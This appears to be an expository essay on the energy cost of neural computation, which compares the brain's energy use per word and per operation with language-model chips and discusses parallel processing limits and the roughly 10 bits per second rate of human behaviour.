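In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimates that the average neuron in the human cortex has 100 millimetres of axon within the grey matter, with an average thickness of 0.3 micrometres. That is about 94,000 square micrometres of membrane, so a spike needs at least 200 million ATP molecules for the axon alone. Lennie's own figure is about 800 million, four times as many, because he scaled up a 2001 energy budget for the rat by David Attwell and Simon Laughlin, who had set r at 4 based on work on squid.

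Synapses use more of a spike's energy than the axon does. The average spike reaches 17,500 synapses, and Lennie assumes that half of them release transmitter. Each release lets ions into the receiving cell, and pumps use energy to remove them.

| Where the energy of one spike goes | Share in Lennie's estimate |
|---|---|
| Currents in the receiving cells | 52% |
| The spike in the axon | 33% |
| The spike in the dendrites and cell body | 6% |
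| Releasing and recycling transmitter | 9% |

One cortical spike and its effects use a total of 2.4 billion ATP molecules. *Energy demands of diverse spiking cells from the neocortex, hippocampus, and thalamus* (Moujahid, D'Anjou and Graña, 2014) takes the energy in ATP to be 50 kilojoules per mole. At that value, the total is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules.

### Why warm spikes are cheaper

Hodgkin's value of 4 for r came from squid axons at 18 °C. When researchers later reconstructed the currents in mammalian axons at 37 °C, they found a ratio of only 1.3. Yu, Hill and McCormick (2012) argue in *Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials* that most of the difference is due to temperature. Another explanation was that mammals had evolved better channels.

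Yu and colleagues simulated a cortical axon whose channels speed up 2.3-fold for every 10 °C, which makes them almost five times faster at 37 °C than at 18 °C. Over that range, r fell from about 4 to 1.41. Two further simulations showed that the saving comes mainly from sodium channels that shut before much potassium has begun to flow. In the first, the voltage followed the short spike of the warm axon while the channels kept their slow, cold speed. The waste returned, so the shorter spike alone doesn't explain the saving. In the second, everything sped up with temperature except the inactivation of the sodium channels, and sodium entry per spike rose as the model got warmer.

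Warming a squid's axon wouldn't achieve all of this. Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the axon stops firing above about 28 °C, and r is still 2.5 at that temperature, so a warm-blooded animal's channels must differ somewhat from a squid's.

Warmth also makes a neuron fire more often in response to the same input, especially above 35 °C, which offsets part of the energy saving. When Yu and colleagues multiplied the sodium entry per spike by the firing rate, the total was lowest between 37 and 42 °C, a range that begins at normal human body temperature. That match is suggestive, but body temperature affects many things besides the brain's energy use.

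Mammalian neurons may not all be so economical. Moujahid and colleagues compared ten model cells and found that r ranged from 1.25 in a thalamic relay cell to more than 7 in a fast-spiking cell from ferret visual cortex. But a fast-spiking cell from rat hippocampus had an r of 1.3, so a cell can fire quickly without wasting much sodium on each spike.

### Why fast firing costs extra

In at least one animal, each spike uses more energy at higher firing rates, so the total energy used on spikes rises faster than the firing rate. *Eigenmannia*, a South American electric fish, discharges 200 to 600 times a second throughout its life, with each fish keeping to its own frequency. Its electric organ consists of modified muscle cells called electrocytes. Lewis and co-workers calculated the ATP used per discharge from the oxygen consumption of whole fish, and found that it rose exponentially with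 frequency.

Joos, Markham and colleagues (2018), in *A model for studying the energetics of sustained high frequency firing*, simulated an electrocyte to find out why. To keep its spikes the same height at higher frequencies, the model cell needed more sodium channels, and more sodium entered with each spike. The synaptic current that triggered the spike used about the same amount of energy at every frequency. But the extra sodium accounted for much less energy than the fish used. Joos and colleagues suspect that most of the rest is used outside the electrocytes, for example to package transmitter in the nerve endings that drive them. The rise in energy use was measured in living fish, but its cause is still uncertain, and neurons might behave differently from electrocytes, which are derived from muscle.

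The pumps also cause a problem in fast-firing cells. Each pump moves three positive charges out of the cell for every two it moves in, and this small outward current shifts the voltage away from threshold. Weerdmeester, Schleimer and Schreiber (2025), in *The electrogenicity of the Na+/K+-ATPase poses challenges for computation*, added this current to a model of the *Eigenmannia* electrocyte. At the fish's natural firing rates, the current was large enough to silence a cell that would otherwise have fired steadily.

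Real electrocytes keep firing, so something must offset the pump current. Weerdmeester and colleagues suggest that extra channels offset it by letting sodium leak in. That restores the firing, but the pumps then have to remove the leaked sodium too. One of every three sodium ions they pump out came in only to balance the pumps' own current, so a third of the pumping does nothing for the spikes.

A steady leak also works only at a steady firing rate, but these fish change their rate abruptly to communicate. When the model's input paused, its pumps slowed down and no longer balanced the leak, so the cell began to fire by itself. When the input increased, the pumps sped up and held the firing rate down. These are model predictions, and Weerdmeester and colleagues know of no measurements showing how electrocytes adjust their number of pumps. The same physics applies to any cell with these pumps,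 but the energy lost is greatest in cells that fire fast and continuously.

Precise timing also takes a lot of energy. *Function and energy consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation* estimates the energy use of the brainstem cells that compare when a sound reaches each ear. Each cell uses 6.2 billion ATP molecules a second to process its inputs, compared with about 1.4 billion for a pyramidal cell in Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget. The true gap may be smaller, because a more detailed model of the pyramidal cell would probably give a higher figure.

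### Why cortical neurons average about one spike a second

Dividing the cortex's energy supply by the energy each spike uses gives the average firing rate. Lennie did this for the human cortex, starting from brain scans of its glucose use.

| Step in Lennie's calculation | ATP molecules per minute |
|---|---|
| Total used by the cortex | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| Used by the sodium–potassium pumps (about half) | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
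| Needed to maintain resting voltages | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| Left for reversing the ion flows caused by spikes | 3.9 × 10²⁰ |

Divided among 19 billion neurons, the last figure comes to 340 million ATP molecules per neuron per second. The pumps use 2.2 billion ATP molecules for each spike, so the average neuron can fire 0.16 times a second, or about once every six seconds.

This estimate is uncertain because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. If the pumps used 60 per cent of the cortex's energy instead of 50, the average rate would nearly double. Lennie also tried a set of assumptions that all reduce the energy each spike uses or increase the energy available, and reached 0.94 spikes a second. AI Impacts concludes from his analysis that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one spike a second.

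Later work lowered the estimated share of energy used by spikes and raised the share used by synapses. Attwell and Laughlin assumed an average firing rate of 4 Hz in the rat and, according to the review *Synapses*, assigned 47 per cent of the energy to spikes and 34 per cent to currents in the receiving cells. The estimate for spikes fell after the discovery that mammalian spikes waste little sodium. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* puts the excess sodium at only 25 per cent and adds that budgets may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the packets that hold transmitter. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* summarises an updated budget by Howarth and co-workers, which gives spikes about 20 per cent and the receiving cells 50 per cent. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests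 that the early budgets put synaptic energy use too low because they were based on too few synapses releasing transmitter.

Yu and colleagues point out that estimates of firing rates below 0.2 Hz depended on the squid's wasteful ratio of 4. Replacing it with 1.3 in Lennie's figures removes about 600 million of the 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike. This raises the average rate only from 0.16 to about 0.22 Hz, because synapses use most of the energy and the correction doesn't affect them.

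Direct recordings tend to give higher averages. *Energetic Constraints* reports means of 1.5 to 4 Hz. But Lennie notes that electrodes detect active neurons more easily than silent ones, so recordings probably overstate the average. The two methods err in different directions, and a reasonable estimate from both is that neurons in the human cortex average about 1 Hz or a little less.

Higher rates would quickly become unsustainable. Lennie estimates that at an average of 1.8 Hz, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain does now, and at 13 Hz, more than the whole body does. At 100 Hz, which Yudkowsky and Soares give as a neuron's maximum rate, the cortex would use 79 times its normal energy. It now uses almost 9 watts, 44 per cent of the brain's consumption, so it would need about 700 watts.

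Neurons can fire at hundreds of hertz only because most others are nearly silent. If ten spikes in 200 milliseconds count as a strong signal, the cortex has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to signal strongly at any moment. Active regions get a larger share of the energy. In the visual cortex, glucose use rises by about half when a person looks at a rich, flickering scene, and Lennie calculates that this would let between one neuron in 63 and one in 25 fire at 50 Hz.

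The constraint seems to be tighter in humans than in rats. A human cortical neuron has longer branches and more synapses, so each spike uses 3.3 times as much energy. But Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that average glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. If the energy supply per neuron is nearly fixed and each spike uses more of it, human neurons must spike less often.

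### Slowness as an economy

There is a good case that low firing rates are economical, but it cannot rest on the energy budget alone. Lennie's calculation takes the cortex's energy supply as given. Doubling the average rate from 0.16 to 0.32 Hz would raise the cortex's consumption by 13 per cent, or a little over one watt. An animal that gained much from the extra spikes could eat slightly more. Explaining why evolution did not raise the rate further therefore requires evidence that extra spikes would bring too little benefit.

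William Levy and Robert Baxter provided part of that explanation in 1996. A group of neurons can represent something by which of its members are active. More active neurons allow more combinations, but each uses more energy than a silent one. A compromise gives the most information per unit of energy, and the more energy a spike uses compared with silence, the fewer neurons should be active. With Lennie's energy figures, the best fraction is about 3 per cent. His estimate for a busy visual cortex is one in 63 to one in 25, or 1.6 to 4 per cent. The agreement is encouraging, though both figures depend on the same estimate of the energy used by a spike.

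Cells with fast membranes also fit the economy argument, because they are found where microsecond timing matters. Elsewhere, a slow membrane saves energy with little disadvantage to the animal.

In Yu and colleagues' model, sodium channels that inactivated faster wasted less sodium. Saving energy per spike therefore can't explain why ion channels take tens of microseconds to switch. Natural selection would have favored faster channels both for their speed and for the energy they saved.

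The most energy-efficient firing rate also depends on the substrate. If signalling used less energy, the same 20 watts would support more activity, and the most efficient rate would be higher.

### Energy per word

Comparing the efficiency of brains and machines requires a task that both can do. Until recently, few tasks allowed a fair comparison, but language models now produce text close in quality to what people write. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy that brains and language models use per word.

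People converse at about 200 words a minute. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules a minute, or 6 joules per word. For comparison, Olin-Ammentorp used published measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. Models process text in tokens, which average about half a word, so he doubled the energy per token to get the energy per word. The models used significantly less energy per word than the brain.

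The result depends heavily on how much of a person's energy use we attribute to the word. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's background activity, reports that performing a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5 per cent. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) attribute only about half of the brain's consumption directly to processing information, and the rest to upkeep, such as rebuilding the cell's internal skeleton and making fats. One could also count the whole body's energy use, since the brain depends on the body to work.

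| What counts towards the cost | Power | Energy per word |
|---|---|---|
| Extra brain activity during a task | 1 W | 0.3 J |
| The brain's information processing | 10 W | 3 J |
| The whole brain | 20 W | 6 J |
| The whole body | 100 W | 30 J |

Olin-Ammentorp defends counting the whole brain's energy use, arguing that its other activities are not optional. That is fair when measuring the energy needed to keep a speaker available, but a person who is talking also sees, balances and remembers, and the language model does none of this. The model's energy use per word of its answer also depends on how much intermediate reasoning it writes. If it writes ten words of reasoning for every word of its answer, each answer word takes eleven times as much energy.

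### Why chips need many users at once

The low energy per word also depends on batching, which means processing requests from many users together. A language model's weights, the numbers that play the part of synaptic strengths, are too large for the fast memory beside a chip's arithmetic units. They sit in separate memory packages, and the chip has to fetch them for every step. If it handles b requests in one step, it can use each fetched weight b times. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

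E(b) = (mb + k)/b = m + k/b

Here k is the energy needed to fetch the weights once, and m is the extra energy for each request. With one user, a token takes m + k. As the batch grows, the energy per token approaches m.

A rough calculation shows how large k can be. An H100 can read its main memory at 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it takes about 3 milliseconds to fetch the weights of a model with 10 billion one-byte weights. If the chip draws 500 watts, fetching uses 1.5 joules per token, or 3 joules per word, not counting the arithmetic. A model four times as large would need 12 joules per word, twice the brain's figure. When 32 users share the fetching, the energy falls to about 0.1 joules per word for the smaller model and 0.4 joules for the larger. Larger batches make each user wait longer for the next token.

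A brain serves only one user, so it gets no benefit from batching. It avoids the energy needed to fetch synaptic strengths from a separate memory, because each synapse stores its strength where it acts. This also gives the brain a very large memory. One estimate, based on how finely synapses vary in size, is that each stores 4.7 bits. With between 100 trillion and a quadrillion synapses, the brain would hold 59 to 590 trillion bytes. The largest of the 170 chips and systems in a survey that Olin-Ammentorp used holds 288 billion bytes, at least 200 times less.

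The brain's advantage in this respect is clearest for a machine that has to work alone. A robot that handles one stream of events in real time can't share its weights across a thousand streams, as a data centre can. So the energy comparison favours chips for answering many people's questions at once, but for a single continuous task it is much closer or favours the brain.

### The cost of learning

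Training a model also takes energy. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a person uses some 22 million watt-hours in 25 years, counting the whole body at 100 watts, which is about as much as it takes to train a model with 10 billion weights. Training the largest models in his comparison took billions of watt-hours, as much as dozens of people use in 25 years. People also keep learning while they work, whereas most language models can't change their weights in use.

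But a trained model can be copied to serve millions of people, while an upbringing produces one adult. Suppose that training takes a billion watt-hours and the model then writes a trillion words, which is an assumed figure. Training adds 3.6 joules per word. A person who talks for two hours a day over 50 years speaks about 440 million words, so the energy of a 25-year upbringing adds about 180 joules per word, although people grow up to do more than talk. On these assumptions, the model uses less learning energy per word because its copies produce so many more words, even though a brain learns on far less energy in total.

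### Energy per synaptic event

Olin-Ammentorp also compares brains and chips at a lower level, by treating one spike arriving at one synapse as equivalent to one multiplication in an artificial network. He assumes an average firing rate of 0.7 Hz:

synaptic events per second = 0.7 × (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) = 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴

Dividing by 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule. Chip makers would write the same figures as operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 systems fall below 3.5 trillion, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it. Olin-Ammentorp expects the gap to keep narrowing and perhaps close within a decade.

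The brain's estimated efficiency, in events per joule, rises with the assumed firing rate. Lennie's rate of 0.16 Hz would reduce it to between 0.8 and 8 trillion events per joule, putting more of today's chips ahead. A lower rate reduces the estimate because the brain does fewer operations while its total power stays the same.

A spike arriving at a synapse isn't really equivalent to a multiplication on a chip. Many spikes release no transmitter at all, which on a chip would be a wasted multiplication. But a synapse's effect also depends on its recent activity, and its strength can change with learning, which a chip needs many operations to imitate. Artificial networks also often multiply by zero, while a synapse that receives no spike uses little energy. Multiplications are a convenient unit for comparing chips with one another, but a twofold or threefold difference between a chip and a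 brain means very little.

These comparisons show no clear lead for the brain in energy per operation, or for chips on tasks that need a large memory and a prompt response to one stream of input. Chips needed decades of development to reach the same range of energy per operation as the brain, which complicates Linden's picture of the neuron as a poor component.

### How far the brain is from the Landauer limit

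Erasing one bit of information during a computation must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. This minimum is called the Landauer limit. If the brain ran close to it, evolution would have had almost no room left to make the brain more efficient.

Olin-Ammentorp's figures imply that one synaptic event uses between 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 10 million to 100 million times the limit. Lennie's figures give a lower estimate because they leave out the energy used for upkeep and resting voltages. The ratio also depends on which event one counts.

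| Event | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Using one ATP molecule | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 28 |
| One synaptic event, from Lennie's cost of a spike | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 4 million |
| One synaptic event, from Olin-Ammentorp's estimate | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹³ J | 10 million to 100 million |
| One cortical spike and its effects | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ J | 70 billion |
| One bit of speech, at about 10 bits a second | 2 J | 7 × 10²⁰ |

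Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, start instead from a definition of the computation that a single neuron performs and reach a factor of about 100 million, which is also far from one.

Two arguments nevertheless place the brain near its limit. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, calculate that the Landauer limit for the brain's work is 2.37 watts. They compare this with the roughly 3 watts that the brain spends on computing and communicating, and conclude that it is 79 per cent efficient. They propose that groups of neurons store information in repeating patterns of spikes. From the number of possible patterns they derive a storage capacity of 7.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes, and from that a speed of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. Charging each operation with the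 erasure of 128 bits gives

6.24 × 10¹⁸ × 128 × kT ln 2 = 2.37 watts

The storage capacity is the weak step, because Ma and Guo count spike patterns as different if their spike times differ by the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. No neuron could use such a small difference. In Faisal and Laughlin's simulations, the timing of spikes in a thin axon varied by about half a millisecond, and each spike carried about 3 bits. Ma and Guo also give a more cautious capacity of 8.24 × 10¹⁵ bytes, which still relies on the Planck time. Using it in the same formula lowers the limit to 2.6 milliwatts and the efficiency to less than 0.1 per cent.

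Ma and Guo support their figure with a second method, which counts the operations performed by spikes. It gives up to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ a second, but only if all 86 billion neurons fire 2,000 times a second. The 3 watts is the power of a real brain, whose neurons fire about once a second. At 0.7 Hz, the second method gives a limit of 0.23 milliwatts, about 13,000 times lower than 3 watts, even if every synaptic input counts as a 64-bit calculation. The closeness of 2.37 to 3, which they take as evidence for their theory of the brain, comes from their assumptions.

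Jacob Cannell's post *Brain Efficiency* makes a more serious case. It argues that the theoretical minimum energy of kT ln 2 per erased bit is the wrong standard for a working computer, which has to keep its bits reliable, add up signals with some precision and move the results from place to place. Each requirement raises the practical minimum. Cannell does not claim that neurons reach the theoretical one.

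A rough calculation, with round numbers that are not Cannell's, shows how much this reasoning could narrow the gap. Random thermal motion crosses an energy barrier of height E with a probability of about exp(−E/kT), so a very reliable switch needs a barrier of perhaps 40 kT. A synapse that counts randomly arriving particles needs about 26², or 676, of them to distinguish the 26 levels that correspond to 4.7 bits. If each particle uses 40 kT, the total is about 10⁻¹⁶ joules. Olin-Ammentorp's range is then 250 to 2,500 times the minimum, instead of 10 million times or more. Including Levy and Calvert's factor of 35 for communication, and a factor of two for upkeep, would reduce the remaining gap to a factor of between 4 and 40.

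Critics of the near-limit view reply that particular designs, not the laws of physics, require this extra energy. Moving a bit is the clearest example. Charging a millimetre of ordinary chip wire to one volt takes about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about the same as a spike uses to travel a millimetre along a thin axon. This match depends on the voltage chosen, because the wire's energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. Using a tenth of a volt would cut the energy a hundredfold if the receiver could still detect the signal. Light in a fibre loses very little energy over a millimetre. A machine can also avoid some of the energy loss that Landauer's principle sets for erasing bits by computing reversibly, without erasing its intermediate results, though it has to run slowly to save much energy.

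The critics make the stronger case about physical limits, but Cannell's reasoning is more persuasive about neurons. Most of a brain's energy use follows from having to send spikes along membrane-covered axons and add them up at noisy synapses, and retuning could probably reduce it by a factor of tens at most. A different substrate would not have the same energy requirements.

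## What parallel processing makes up for and what it cannot

A person can catch a ball or pick out a friend's face in a crowd in well under a second, even though neurons take milliseconds to respond. The brain manages this mainly by doing many things at once. How well that works depends on a task's serial depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence because each needs the result of the one before.

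### A hundred steps in half a second

Bostrom's limit of about a hundred sequential steps restates an older argument. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard set it out in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). A neuron takes a few milliseconds to collect its inputs and respond, while people complete quite complex acts of perception and response in a few hundred milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds a step,

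500 ms / 5 ms = 100 steps

Artificial intelligence programs of the time needed millions of steps for comparable tasks, so Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain could not be running anything like them. They proposed networks of simple units that all work at once and store information in the connections between them.

The figure of a hundred steps is a round number. Half a second has room for 250 steps of 2 milliseconds or 50 steps of 10 milliseconds, but no plausible step length gives anything near a million. The argument limits only how many steps can run in sequence, not the total amount of work. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain processes at least 70 trillion synaptic events a second. That is at least 35 trillion in half a second, or 350 billion for each of the hundred steps.

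### An animal in a photograph

In *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System* (1996), Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot measured how quickly the brain can do a hard visual task. They showed 15 people photographs that were new to them, each for 20 milliseconds, too briefly for their eyes to move. Half the photographs contained an animal, which could be of almost any kind and anywhere in the scene. The volunteers held down a button and let go if they saw an animal. They were right 94 per cent of the time, with a typical reaction time of 445 milliseconds.

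Much of that time went to deciding and moving the hand. To time the visual processing separately, Thorpe and his colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The average signals for pictures with and without animals began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared, so by then the brain had done most of the processing needed to tell them apart.

If each stage takes 10 milliseconds, 150 milliseconds is enough for 15 stages. The route from the eye to the areas of the temporal lobe that recognise objects has roughly ten, which leaves little time for signals to go back and forth. A cortical neuron firing at 100 Hz produces only one spike in 10 milliseconds, so the next stage has to respond to a pattern of single spikes across many neurons rather than to each neuron's firing rate.

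Rufin VanRullen and Thorpe tested in 2001 whether the early signal reflected recognition of animals or just some simple difference between the two sets of pictures, such as colour. They used pictures of animals and vehicles and changed which of them people had to look for, so the same picture was a target in one session and not in another. Signals that depended on what the person was looking for still appeared at about 150 milliseconds. But Kar and colleagues (2019) found that the monkey's visual cortex took about 30 milliseconds longer to identify the objects in harder images, probably because these needed feedback between areas.

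### Memory on the spot and a head start

Storing memory at the synapses saves the brain time as well as energy. An H100 chip reads its main memory at 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it would need about 18 seconds to read all the brain's synaptic strengths once, even at the lower estimate of 59 trillion bytes.

Some biologists doubt that synapses hold memories for life. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, points out that most of the tiny spines that carry synapses in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks, while memories can last for decades. Cook proposes that the pattern of active genes in the cell nucleus holds the lasting record. This is a minority view, and Cook accepts that other proposals for storage inside the cell lack a known way to turn the record back into spikes within the second or so that recall takes. Even if Cook is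 right about long-term storage, synapses still have to hold the strengths the brain uses from moment to moment.

Prediction also offsets delay, by letting the brain start before the information arrives. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 2 metres in 100 milliseconds, so to catch it the brain has to aim at where the ball will be rather than where it appears to be. The brain also predicts the effects of its own actions. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, describes how a signal about each eye movement reaches the sensory circuits, which can then allow for the shift in the image.

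Prediction doesn't help when something unexpected happens. In 1987 Peter McLeod filmed international cricketers batting on a pitch prepared to make the ball move unpredictably after it bounced. The batsmen took about 200 milliseconds to adjust, much the same as ordinary people in laboratory tests of reaction time. Their skill seems to come from reading the ball's flight early, not from a faster nervous system.

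The body handles some surprises with quicker, cruder circuits. In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019) analyse control systems in which one layer plans and another reacts. A cyclist on a rough trail sees the bends early enough to plan for them with slow processing, while reflexes deal with the bumps. Because neither layer has to be both fast and accurate, the two together can perform better than their individual limits would suggest.

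### How much one neuron does in a step

Under the hundred-step argument, a brain can still compute more if each step does more. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure how much one neuron does in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They began with a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal neuron from rat cortex, with branching dendrites and several kinds of ion channel. They fed random spikes into its synapses, recorded its output millisecond by millisecond, and trained artificial networks to predict that output from the same input.

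Matching the model neuron well took a network of five to eight layers, such as one with seven layers of 128 units each. Most of the complexity came from one type of channel, the NMDA receptor. It passes much current only if transmitter has reached it and the local membrane voltage is already raised, so inputs that arrive close together on the same branch reinforce one another. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

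This is good evidence that a pyramidal neuron does more than add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold. It is weaker evidence that each neuron does as much useful computation for the brain as a seven-layer network would. A system can be hard to imitate without being good at computing. Predicting a waterfall's splashes, for example, would also take a large network. The inputs were also random, and nobody knows whether real inputs are arranged to take advantage of these interactions, or whether learning can tune them well enough.

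The size of the network needed to copy a neuron also depends on the type of network. Spieler and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same model neuron with fewer than ten thousand adjustable parameters, whereas the original network had needed millions. Their network had internal memory that decayed slowly, as a neuron's voltage does, which suited the task better. So "one neuron equals a seven-layer network" describes one way of copying a neuron. Complex dendrites probably let the brain do more in each of its hundred steps, but they don't increase the number of steps.

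### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors would bring smaller gains than many people hoped. The reasoning is simple. Suppose a task takes one unit of time on a single processor, and a fraction p of the work can be shared out. With N processors, the shared part takes p/N, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The speed-up is therefore

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

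S never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large N becomes. If 5 per cent of the task is serial, no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster.

| Serial share of the task | 10 processors | 100 processors | 1,000 processors | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

The formula overestimates how much brains gain from parallel processing, because it assumes that any processor can take on any part of the work. A neuron wired to detect edges in one corner of the visual field can't help with a sum.

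Making every processor k times faster, by contrast, shortens the serial part as well as the shared part, so the whole formula is multiplied by k. With tens of billions of neurons, the brain is already so far to the right of the table that adding more would hardly speed up a fixed task, but faster neurons would still speed it up.

More neurons can still be useful because they let a brain do a larger task in the same time. The computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar point about supercomputers in 1988. An animal with a bigger visual cortex may not see any sooner, but it could see finer detail or tell more kinds of objects apart.

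### Faces and sums

Parallel processing makes up for slow neurons almost completely in tasks like recognising a face. Neurons can examine every part of the image at the same time and pass their results through a few tens of steps. A machine with the same number of steps, each taking a microsecond, would finish thousands of times sooner, but an animal with slow muscles would gain little from the extra speed.

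Multiplying two four-digit numbers in your head by the usual method takes 16 small multiplications and about as many additions, with carried digits to remember. At one second per step, that takes about half a minute. Nearly all of the brain's neurons are of no help, because you do one small operation at a time.

Multiplication can be done in parallel, though. A computer chip does all the small multiplications at once and combines the results in a few layers of adders. People do it serially because they have no such circuit and can't grow one when they need it. Some other problems seem to be serial on any hardware. An example is to square a number, divide by a very large number whose factors nobody knows, keep the remainder, and repeat a million times. No one has found a way to reach the millionth result much sooner by splitting up the work, so the only known way to speed it up much is to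 make each step faster. Cryptographers have used this to build puzzles that take a set time to solve.

Practice can sometimes replace steps with memory. A child works out 7 × 8 by counting, while an adult remembers 56. Experienced chess players similarly recognise promising moves that a beginner would have to find by search. This suits the brain, which has a vast memory that it can search in parallel. But memory helps only with situations that resemble ones the person has met before, and a long chain of reasoning about something new still has to proceed one step at a time.

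### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how fast that chain moves, using measurements of human performance from laboratory studies, typing tests and world records. The rate was about 10 bits of information a second for almost all of them.

Their main example is a fast typist copying a text at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 10 characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces

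10 characters per second × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The calculation ignores how hard the typist strikes each key, because that doesn't affect the text. Expert typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, which suggests that they rely on the predictability of English.

The same method works for tasks with a known number of possible outcomes. A Rubik's Cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so someone who has memorised one has taken in about 65 bits.

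| Task | Information and time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's Cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Playing StarCraft at its most intense | 1,000 actions a minute, at 1 bit each | 16.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 characters a second, at 1 bit each | 28–45 |

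"About 10" is therefore a loose description of values between roughly 5 and 50 bits a second. Zheng and Meister say some of their figures could be off by a factor of two either way. Their figure of 7 bits a second for the best Tetris players looks like a slip, because 36 possible placements at three or four pieces a second would be 16 to 21. They compare the typist's rate with that of the 6 million cone cells in one eye, which can each transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in total. That is about 100 million times as much as the typist produces, so these uncertainties matter little to the comparison.

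That ratio compares two different kinds of quantity, which makes it less mysterious than it sounds. The count for the eye includes everything the cones could transmit, useful or not, even though neighbouring cones mostly receive the same light. The count for the typist includes only the information the task requires, so it would leave out a smell of burning that the typist noticed. But even the output of a single eye, which Zheng and Meister put at up to 100 million bits a second, is so much larger than 10 bits a second that counting both in the same way would be unlikely to close the gap.

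### What the estimate leaves out

Blindfolded cubers divide their time about equally between inspecting the cube and turning it, and they take in information at about the same rate as typists put it out, so slow fingers are not the explanation. Zheng and Meister also answer the objection that we see a whole detailed scene at a glance by pointing out that vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze and that people remember surprisingly little of what lies outside their attention. *Vision* (2025) cites work from the 1950s that estimated that people can recognise about 40 bits a second.

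The best objection concerns everything people do without thinking. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the case was "airtight" for conscious tasks, but that including unconscious ones such as walking could give much higher rates. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, estimates that describing the body's basic posture alone would take about 465 bits a second. The page is on the website of Paradromics, a brain-implant company with an interest in high numbers, but the point is fair.

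Jiang offers a way to reconcile the two. When a skilled cuber turns a face of the cube, the brain has to position the fingers, steady the grip and correct small errors, all quickly and precisely. Zheng and Meister's method counts only the choice of which face to turn, so 10 bits a second measures how quickly people choose between actions and leaves out the processing needed to carry them out. Angle's figure may be too high, because a walking body moves regularly and much of its posture follows from its position a moment earlier.

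People might also have faster thoughts that they never express through movement or speech. Zheng and Meister doubt it, citing the game of Twenty Questions, in which people take a few seconds to think of one thing out of about a million, or 20 bits. Jiang considers the question open because every measurement so far depends on someone doing or reporting something.

### Whether faster neurons would help

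Zheng and Meister reject the idea that people think slowly because neurons are poor components. A spike carries about 2 bits, so one cortical neuron firing a few times a second transmits around 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person does. They also argue that noise doesn't make huge numbers of neurons necessary, because some single neurons in the monkey's cortex can distinguish two stimuli as well as the monkey can.

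Doing one thing at a time seems to hold people back. If two tasks both require a decision, the second decision has to wait until the first is finished. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another. Yet a realistic model of a simple decision needs only 2,000 neurons, and the prefrontal cortex, which does much of the brain's planning, has about a billion.

*Vision* attributes the bottleneck to the energy that neural computation uses. That may well explain why the brain discards so much of what the eye sends it, but it doesn't explain well why the brain makes decisions one at a time. At 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike, a value derived from Lennie's figures, 2,000 neurons firing 50 times a second would use 20 millionths of a watt. The brain could run thousands of such circuits on a small fraction of its 20 watts, although supplying each with its own perceptions and memories would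 take more power.

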